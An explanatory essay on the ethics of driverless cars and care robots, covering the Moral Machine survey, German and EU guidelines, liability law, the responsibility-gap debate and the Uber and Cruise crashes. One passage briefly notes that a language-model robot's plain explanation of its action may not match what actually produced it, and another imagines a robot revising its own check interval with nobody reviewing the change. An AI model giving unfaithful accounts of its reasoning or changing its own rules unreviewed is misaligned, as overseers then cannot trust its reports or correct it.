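The largest attempt to find out what the public wants was the Moral Machine, an online game that went live in June 2016. Each dilemma showed a driverless car that would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Players clicked on the outcome they preferred, in sessions of 13 dilemmas. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

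The game varied nine factors, including the number of characters, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Because it varied several at once, the researchers could work out how much each mattered on average across all the others. Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones, so players chose the young about three times in four. Players also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly.

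The researchers then sorted 130 countries into three groups by their players' answers:

- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** Countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, where the preferences for the young and for people of high status were much weaker.
- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some territories with French influence, where both preferences were much stronger. Players there also strongly favoured women and fit people, and had a weaker preference for humans over pets.

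Players from more unequal countries favoured high-status characters over low-status ones more strongly. A car that followed local opinion would therefore favour the rich most where inequality is already greatest, which is a good reason not to treat such answers as instructions.

Researchers still use data from the car-crash game as a measure of national values. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) tests voting methods by treating each of 137 countries as one voter, so a small country counts as much as a large one. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) adapts four countries' scores to test social robots in dilemmas where nobody dies. On its scale for sparing more lives, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0. Japan's zero means only that it had the weakest preference among 117 countries, not that its players ignored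 the number of lives at stake. The crashes in the game also differ greatly from the situations a robot would face in someone's living room.

The game has other limits, and Awad and his co-authors acknowledge several. Players volunteered, and were probably more representative of internet users interested in driverless cars than of their countries' populations. The game presented every outcome, and every character's age and occupation, as certain, whereas a real car has only probabilities. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* found that these probabilities affect people's choices, with people more likely to prefer saving pedestrians as the pedestrians' risk rose. De Freitas and colleagues doubt that such dilemmas are common enough to guide engineering.

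### When people can choose equal treatment

The game also gave players no way to say that a victim's sex or age should not count. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain similar questions. About half had to choose which group the car should kill, and 87.7% of them saved women over men. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% did. Equal treatment was their most common answer to every question except the one about numbers, where people still wanted the car to save more lives.

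In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine researchers objected that the first two options mentioned killing but the third did not. They argued that an equally accurate third option would have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording in a second study, in which the car decided whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose to ignore sex, fitness and status, but support for ignoring age fell from 77.3% to 61.1%, and a small majority now wanted to spare people who obeyed the law.

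The reply also contained new data from 585,531 players, who used sliders to state how much each factor should matter. The midpoint, which meant equal treatment, was the most common answer for sex, fitness and status, but not for age. However, each slider started at a position the game had estimated from the player's earlier choices, which may have biased the answers towards those choices.

Equal treatment does not tell a car what to do, either. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people really want impartiality, meaning that personal features have no influence, and that the car then needs a further rule. They offered 102 people three such rules. The car could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim from one accident to the next. The table gives the share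 of answers that ignored the personal feature:

| Choice between | Bigman and Gray, second study | Paulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A man and a woman | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| High and low social status | 84.7% | 73.5% |
| A young and an old person | 61.1% | 41.2% |

The study in the second column had only 102 participants and used different wording, so its lower figures don't show that opinion has changed. But both studies found that people are much less willing to ignore age than sex or status.

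Staying on course was the most popular of the three rules, at 76%, compared with 67% for random choice and 61% for alternating. But if a mother and her child are both in front of the car, and swerving either way would save one of them, staying on course kills both. Paulo and colleagues suggest combining rules, so that the car first narrows its options to those with the fewest deaths and then chooses between them at random.

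In three experiments, Matros, Bilen and Matros (2026) found support for another rule, which gives passengers and pedestrians equal chances of survival even when one side has more people. With one passenger and five pedestrians, an average of three people would die under this rule, compared with one under a rule that always saves the larger group. This finding is hard to reconcile with the strong preference for saving more lives in the earlier studies. People's apparent preferences depend a good deal on the options researchers give them.

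### What the German and European experts recommended

Germany's transport minister appointed 14 experts in 2016, under a former constitutional judge, to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced 20 rules. Four of them bear directly on how a car should treat people:

- Rule 2 allows governments to license automated cars only if they promise to do less harm than human drivers.
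- Rule 5 wants cars to drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.
- Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property.
- Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another.

Rule 9 clearly rules out the Moral Machine players' preference for the young. It is less clear on whether a car should save the greater number of people, because it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The Commission compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk before anybody knows who those few will be. This argument works only if the programming lowers the risk equally for every road user. A car that moves away from a truck and towards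 a small car, as in Goodall's example, would not meet that condition, even if it made traffic safer overall. The Commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and its members could not agree on cases in which all the possible victims are already in danger.

Three years later, an expert group advising the European Commission published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), which makes 20 recommendations on safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. The group's chairman, Jean-François Bonnefon, was one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, but the report does not rank victims. It treats a dilemma as the extreme end of ordinary risk management. The car's behaviour in a dilemma is acceptable by default if the car distributed risk properly beforehand and no reasonable earlier action would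 have prevented the situation.

Their fifth recommendation uses cyclists as its example. Researchers would compare each group's share of road deaths with its share of the time people spend on the road. If cyclists accounted for 4% of the hours and 12% of the deaths, for instance, they would suffer three times their share. Regulators could then require manufacturers to show how their cars reduce this ratio, perhaps by slowing down near cyclists or giving them more space. These changes must not increase the total harm to other road users. Bonnefon and colleagues say this would correct an inequality that human drivers partly cause, without valuing a cyclist's safety more than anyone else's.

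The fourth recommendation, that comfort and efficiency never justify breaking a traffic rule, is stricter than current practice in San Francisco. A Waymo that crosses a double yellow line to pass a delivery truck would probably violate it.

### What became law

In August 2017, the German government adopted an action plan to implement its commission's rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Germany's 2021 Autonomous Driving Act requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that reduces harm, gives human life the highest priority, and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The Act omits the commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another, but it doesn't require cars to save the larger group.

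A 2022 decree added that a car may not put its occupants' protection above other people's. Lawyers call this the "Mercedes rule" because a Mercedes representative had said that the company's driverless cars would put their occupants first. It is a rare case of a government overruling a carmaker's stated moral priority.

Elsewhere the law is more general. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) found that United Nations and EU rules define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and mostly concern death and injury. It found Germany's decree ambiguous, since some parts assume no risk at all and others assume no unreasonable risk. None of these definitions specifies how long the taxi should wait behind the cyclist.

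There is less to report from industry. IEEE 2846 does not set a value for a cyclist's safety, the Munich planner is research software, and Waymo has not published its objective function.

### Four ways to settle the cyclist's case

**An expert committee** can spend months working out its reasons and can reject a popular prejudice, as the German one did. But nobody elected its members. The German commission included managers from Daimler and Volkswagen and the president of the country's largest automobile club, but nobody from an organisation for cyclists or pedestrians. Both committees tell the taxi to take more care near the cyclist, but neither says how much delay it should accept to do so, and "as little risk as possible", taken literally, would mean never overtaking her.

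A public survey asks the people who will live with the result, and they agree more about everyday risk than the Moral Machine suggests. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) found in a representative German survey that people would accept some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users. *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) then compared almost 11,000 people in eight countries. In every country, most participants weighed the severity of an accident as well as its probability. Bonnefon's earlier surveys had found a conflict between the car people approve of and the car they would buy, but this conflict disappeared. Participants gave cyclists extra protection only to account for how easily they are hurt.

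These results support counting the cyclist's risk fully, but they concern how to share risk, not how many seconds to wait. A survey could also ask how long the car should wait, and in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues developed a way to turn public preferences into a function that a car could use. But few people can intuitively judge a risk of one in 100 million. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* also found that answers depend strongly on whether people imagine themselves as passengers, pedestrians or observers. If most participants never cycle, they may choose a short wait that leaves the cyclist at greater risk.

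**The car's owner** could decide. In 2017 the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob", which an owner could turn from altruistic through impartial to egoistic. The best argument for it is that people should make their own moral decisions. The German commission shared this concern. It described a driver on a hillside road who must either go over the cliff or risk killing children, and worried that a programmer, rather than the driver, would decide whether the driver dies.

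That is a good reason to let owners accept more danger or delay for themselves. It is no reason to let them put more danger on a cyclist, who has no access to the knob. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller (2017) added that free choice can leave everybody worse off. Take a town of 1,000 people who all cycle and all own driverless cars. A patient setting costs each owner two minutes a day, and if every car uses it, each person gains safety as a cyclist that is worth five minutes a day to them. Everyone comes out three minutes ahead. But an owner's own car provides only a thousandth of that safety, worth 0.3 seconds to the owner, so each does better by switching to the impatient setting. If they all switch, they all lose the three minutes. (The figures are illustrative.)

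Money makes the problem worse. An expert quoted by the science news service Scimex imagined a market in which cars that always sacrifice their passengers sell for a tenth of the price of cars that protect them. A taxi is owned by a company, so its passengers would have no more control over the knob than the cyclist does.

**Legislation** binds every car, including those whose owners would rather not wait, and cyclists can vote for the people who write it. Lawmakers have already settled part of the question for human drivers. Since 2020, German traffic rules have required cars to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist in town and 2 metres elsewhere. This moral constraint is easy to check because it is set as a distance. If the road is too narrow, the driver must stay behind the cyclist until there is room, however many passengers are in the car.

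Lawmakers are slow, though, and they tend to avoid the hardest questions, as Germany's did with the choice between many lives and few. Drivers usually outnumber cyclists among voters, and children cannot vote. A law that only demanded fewer deaths in total could let cars shift danger onto cyclists. Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a lawyer, therefore want safety criteria to cover whether risk is shifted onto vulnerable people, as well as overall risk.

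For the taxi, legislation is the best way to set the minimum, because the cyclist needs protection from owners and companies that would choose differently. A committee can draft the rule, and surveys can test whether people accept it. This is much like the "hybrid" of lay intuition and expert judgment that *Goodness behind a wheel* describes. Owners could still wait longer than the law requires. The delay may be small, as it was at the T-junctions that Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated.

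The case for letting the owner choose is much stronger in a private home, where the person who chooses a care robot's settings may also bear most of the risk. The German commission drew this comparison and held that patients must keep the right to decide whether to take their medicine. But if two nursing home residents share a room, one may want frequent checks while the other wants no camera near her bed. Neither can choose for herself without also choosing for the other, so the home needs a rule that both can accept.

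## Who answers for harm when nobody was supervising?

Suppose both roommates accept the nursing home's rule that the robot checks on each of them every two hours at night. One woman falls at five past two and lies on the floor with a broken hip until four. Her family can ask the manager, who chose the interval, to justify it. Now suppose the robot had set the interval itself, after learning from residents' complaints to check less often. The manager didn't choose it, the manufacturer didn't know the robot would, and punishing the robot would achieve nothing. This looks like a responsibility gap, because nobody seems to deserve the blame.

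### An argument that nobody is to blame

Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. He explains that the maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the manual. The user is responsible for whatever the machine does as described there, and the maker is responsible for the rest. But no manual can describe everything a learning machine will do. Sony's robot dog AIBO could learn new ways of walking, and Matthias imagines a later version that learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops around a flat and injures a child.

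Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an autonomous weapon that knowingly bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Put together, the two arguments run roughly as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for harm only if she had control over its cause, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose otherwise.
2. The maker lacks this control, because the machine keeps learning after the sale.
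3. The owner or commander also lacks it, because nobody can predict exactly what the machine will do.
4. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because nobody can punish it.
5. Therefore nobody deserves the blame.

Matthias did not expect society to give up learning machines, so he wanted a moral and legal way to deal with the responsibility gap. Sparrow drew the stricter conclusion that armies should not use autonomous weapons. He holds that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that killing people without that responsibility treats them "like vermin".

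### Does blame require control?

Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, argue that a person can be responsible for harm she couldn't control when it happened. They describe a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car during the seizure, but she is responsible because she knew the risk and chose to drive. In the same way, someone who puts a robot to work is responsible for the kinds of harm she could foresee, even if she couldn't predict when or where they would happen. If she didn't know about a risk, she is excused only if she had no duty to find out about it.

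On this view, a gap in responsibility remains only where the harm was unforeseeable, and most harm from robots is foreseeable. Anyone could foresee that a running robot might knock over a child, or that a resident might fall in the time between two checks.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but too young to be blamed. He thinks it would be unfair to hold the commander entirely responsible for what they do. Lauwaert and Oimann use the same comparison and reach the opposite conclusion. The International Criminal Court took a middle position in 2012 when it convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children and using them to fight, but not of the killings they committed. A court could likewise judge a commander for the decision to use an unpredictable weapon.

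### Makers, owners and machines

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, tests the second premise with the case of an engineer who sends out a highly autonomous vehicle without trying to find out what could go wrong. She cannot predict what it will do, but she is plainly to blame if it injures someone. If carelessness and malice always deserve blame, a responsibility gap can arise only when everyone took proper care. Königs challenges those who believe in such gaps to name conduct that a machine's autonomy would excuse. Matthias could point to a maker who tested the robot dog for years and never saw it gallop, but harm in that case resembles an ordinary accident, such as one caused by a tyre that bursts after passing every inspection.

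Sven Nyholm's *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* argues that robots do not act alone. Nyholm compares them to a child who carries the gun in a bank robbery that an adult planned and supervises. The child carries out most of the robbery, but the adult is responsible. A company that monitors its self-driving cars and rewrites their software when it dislikes how they drive is in the adult's position. Nyholm thinks the main question is which people are most responsible. To answer it, he suggests asking who can stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it and who understands how it works.

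With a driverless taxi, the company fills nearly all the relevant roles: it can switch the car off, shape its behaviour, observe it and understand its software. With a nursing home robot on its night round, the manager can switch it off, the residents' complaints have shaped its behaviour, the night staff are best placed to observe it and the manufacturer understands the software. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies to Nyholm that the worry about responsibility remains when several people are involved but have no obvious shared project. This objection is stronger for the nursing home robot than for the taxi because more people share the roles.

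When several people are at fault for a harm, the difficulty is dividing the blame, which is a different problem from having no one to blame. For example, when the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987 and nearly 200 people died, someone had left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had given the captain no warning light.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that accidents with AI usually involve such an "abundance" of responsible people. He separates answering for harm from being at fault. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own still owes the parents an account of what happened and what care he took. Kiener thinks anyone who helped cause a harm they had a duty to guard against owes a similar account. The woman with the broken hip could then demand one from both the manager and the engineers, though their partial accounts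 may not add up to a full one.

The fourth premise is the most secure. Sparrow considers docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it, and argues that none of these is punishment unless the robot can suffer in a way that moves people. To count as punishment, the treatment would have to leave people feeling that they had seriously wronged the robot if it later turned out to be innocent.

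In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. The jurors moved some of the AI's share to the victim or the AI's user in 27% to 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted.

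None of these cases involved a robot, but people injured by robots could face the same result. A victim who is 1% at fault for a $100,000 injury would recover $99,000 under the more common American approach, but nothing under the strictest rule, contributory negligence.

### Would a gap do any harm?

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, distinguishes gaps in blame, explanation and compensation. Königs thinks a gap in blame would do little harm, because it would arise only where people had been careful, so it would give nobody a reason to be careless, and because people can owe damages without being to blame. An army could show respect for the people its weapons killed by building a monument or holding a minute's silence. Lauwaert and Oimann similarly mention funerals. But a family would not learn from a monument why someone died, which Sparrow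 thinks they are entitled to know.

Danaher goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps. A doctor who can save only one of two patients has to live with letting the other die, and leaving the choice to a machine could spare the doctor that burden. This has some appeal when every option is terrible. However, the same gap could also help a hospital escape blame for having bought too few ventilators.

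Compensation is the easiest problem to solve. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was at fault, as a way to handle cases where complicated technology makes causes hard to prove. But payment alone does not establish who could have prevented the harm.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber was developing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a human supervisor, Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over when necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the software did:

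| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other" again |
| 1.2 | It identified a bicycle in the car's path and started a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, and the car sounded an alarm and began to slow |
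| 0 | The car hit her at 39 mph |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. It never identified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had made no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms made the car brake for no reason. It had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. If the car had braked at 7 m/s², the hardest braking Uber's software allowed, as soon as it recognised the danger, it would have hit her at under 20 mph. (This ignores the moment that brakes take to reach full force.)

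People at Uber chose to have the car wait a second before braking and relied on the operator to cover the risk. A few months earlier, they had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The car had not learned this delay on its own, so none of this fits Matthias's argument.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone had been streaming a television programme, and she looked up about a second before the impact. The board also blamed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak oversight of its operators, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

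Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) explains the term to mean that the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame for failures that a much wider system produced. Vasquez did fail at her job, so the blame had some basis. But Uber's designers had more reason to expect that failure than any other, because people monitor a machine poorly when they almost never have to intervene.

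### What Cruise left out

When a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, there was no operator inside to blame, and the human driver who had hit her first had fled. The taxi braked before it struck her, but its software misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. The taxi then tried to pull over instead of staying where it was, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but the car did not detect that she was underneath.

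Cruise staff knew by the next morning that the car had dragged the woman. When they met regulators, they played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection interrupted the video at some of the meetings. The company's written report to the federal road safety regulator also left out the dragging.

Cruise paid three penalties, all for what it told or failed to tell officials. California's utilities commission fined it $112,500, and the federal regulator fined it $1.5 million. A federal criminal case over the false report ended with a $500,000 fine and an agreement to defer prosecution. For the injury itself, Cruise reportedly paid the woman a settlement of $8 million to $12 million. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other senior staff.

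So there was no gap in compensation, and the company had to answer for its conduct afterwards. Nobody faced charges over the design of the pull-over manoeuvre. That may be fair if the engineers took proper care, but outsiders could not begin to judge whether they had until the full recording was available to them.

### Does moral reasoning widen the gap?

Sparrow argues that the more a machine decides for itself, the less responsible other people are for what it does. If he is right, giving a robot moral reasoning leaves people less responsible for the harm it does. A manager who sets the interval between a robot's night checks is responsible for that interval. But if the robot sets the interval itself by weighing safety against privacy, she can say that the judgment was not hers.

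Königs's example of the engineer shows why that excuse is weak. Letting a robot make the judgment is itself a human decision, and a manager who never asked how the robot weighs safety against privacy has been careless. The excuse may still work in practice if juries accept it.

Moral reasoning could also help by leaving a record of reasons, depending on how engineers build it. Matthias notes that people can read and correct explicit rules, but can judge a neural network only by its behaviour.

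The Andersons' medication robot has explicit rules. If it failed to report a refused tablet and the patient became ill, an investigator could trace the failure to a case an ethicist had entered. The ethicist and the home that adopted the rule could then explain their decisions. A robot that had gradually learned to check on patients less often might log every check without recording why it checked when it did. A robot that runs on a language model could give a plain explanation of its action, but that explanation may not match what produced the action.

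A record cannot answer for harm by itself. Nyholm points out that a car cannot discuss the reasons for its actions or take responsibility for them. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* treats demanding answers as a way to work out who is responsible, and a record helps people give those answers. Sifakis likewise treats accountability as an institutional question, separate from how the machine behaves.

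A robot's moral reasoning makes it easier to assign responsibility for harm when people can read its rules and a named person has approved them, but harder when the robot revises its own rules and nobody reviews the changes. Ordinary logs can provide much of the same benefit. Investigators could reconstruct the Uber and Cruise crashes almost second by second, although neither company's car reasoned about ethics.

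### How the law assigns responsibility

Müller suspects that people who work in ethics and policy underestimate how much existing rules, such as product liability, cover. Newer laws extend these rules, mostly by naming in advance a company that must answer for harm.

In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take responsibility for how each authorised self-driving vehicle drives. These vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. If the car breaks the rules, the government can fine the company or withdraw the car's authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information, which is the kind of omission Cruise made, and the penalty is heavier if someone dies or is seriously hurt. Under a 2018 law, a person injured by a self-driving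 car can claim from its insurer, which can then claim against the manufacturer.

Most of the 2024 Act still needs detailed regulations. In 2025 the government announced that pilot schemes for driverless taxi and bus services could begin in spring 2026. It planned to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

In California, police can now issue driverless-car companies a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance." The notice carries no fixed fine, but it goes to the state's motor vehicle department, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit. Injury claims fall under ordinary negligence and product liability law, and companies must show that they can pay $5 million in damages.

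These British and Californian rules cover only road vehicles. The woman with the broken hip would get nothing from them.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, including care robots. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects and counts software as a product. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after the sale. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses.

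The woman could therefore claim against the manufacturer if the robot had learned to leave her for two hours. But the manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless her country has removed this defence. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that a gap may remain for unforeseeable harm, which is close to this case. If the manager had chosen two hours, the robot would probably not be defective, and the woman would have to sue the home and prove that its choice was careless. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

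The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover a loss of privacy on its own, though data protection law may. A robot that nags a resident forty times a day, reports her refusals against her wishes or replaces her only regular visitor causes no damage that the directive covers, unless this makes her ill.

Two practical problems remain even for injuries. The first is finding someone to hold responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes this problem for AI systems that have no identifiable owner. With care robots, it is more likely to arise because a small manufacturer has gone bankrupt while its robots are still in use. The second problem is proving what happened. A resident with dementia may be unable to describe what happened to her, so her claim could depend on a log that only the manufacturer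 or the home can read.
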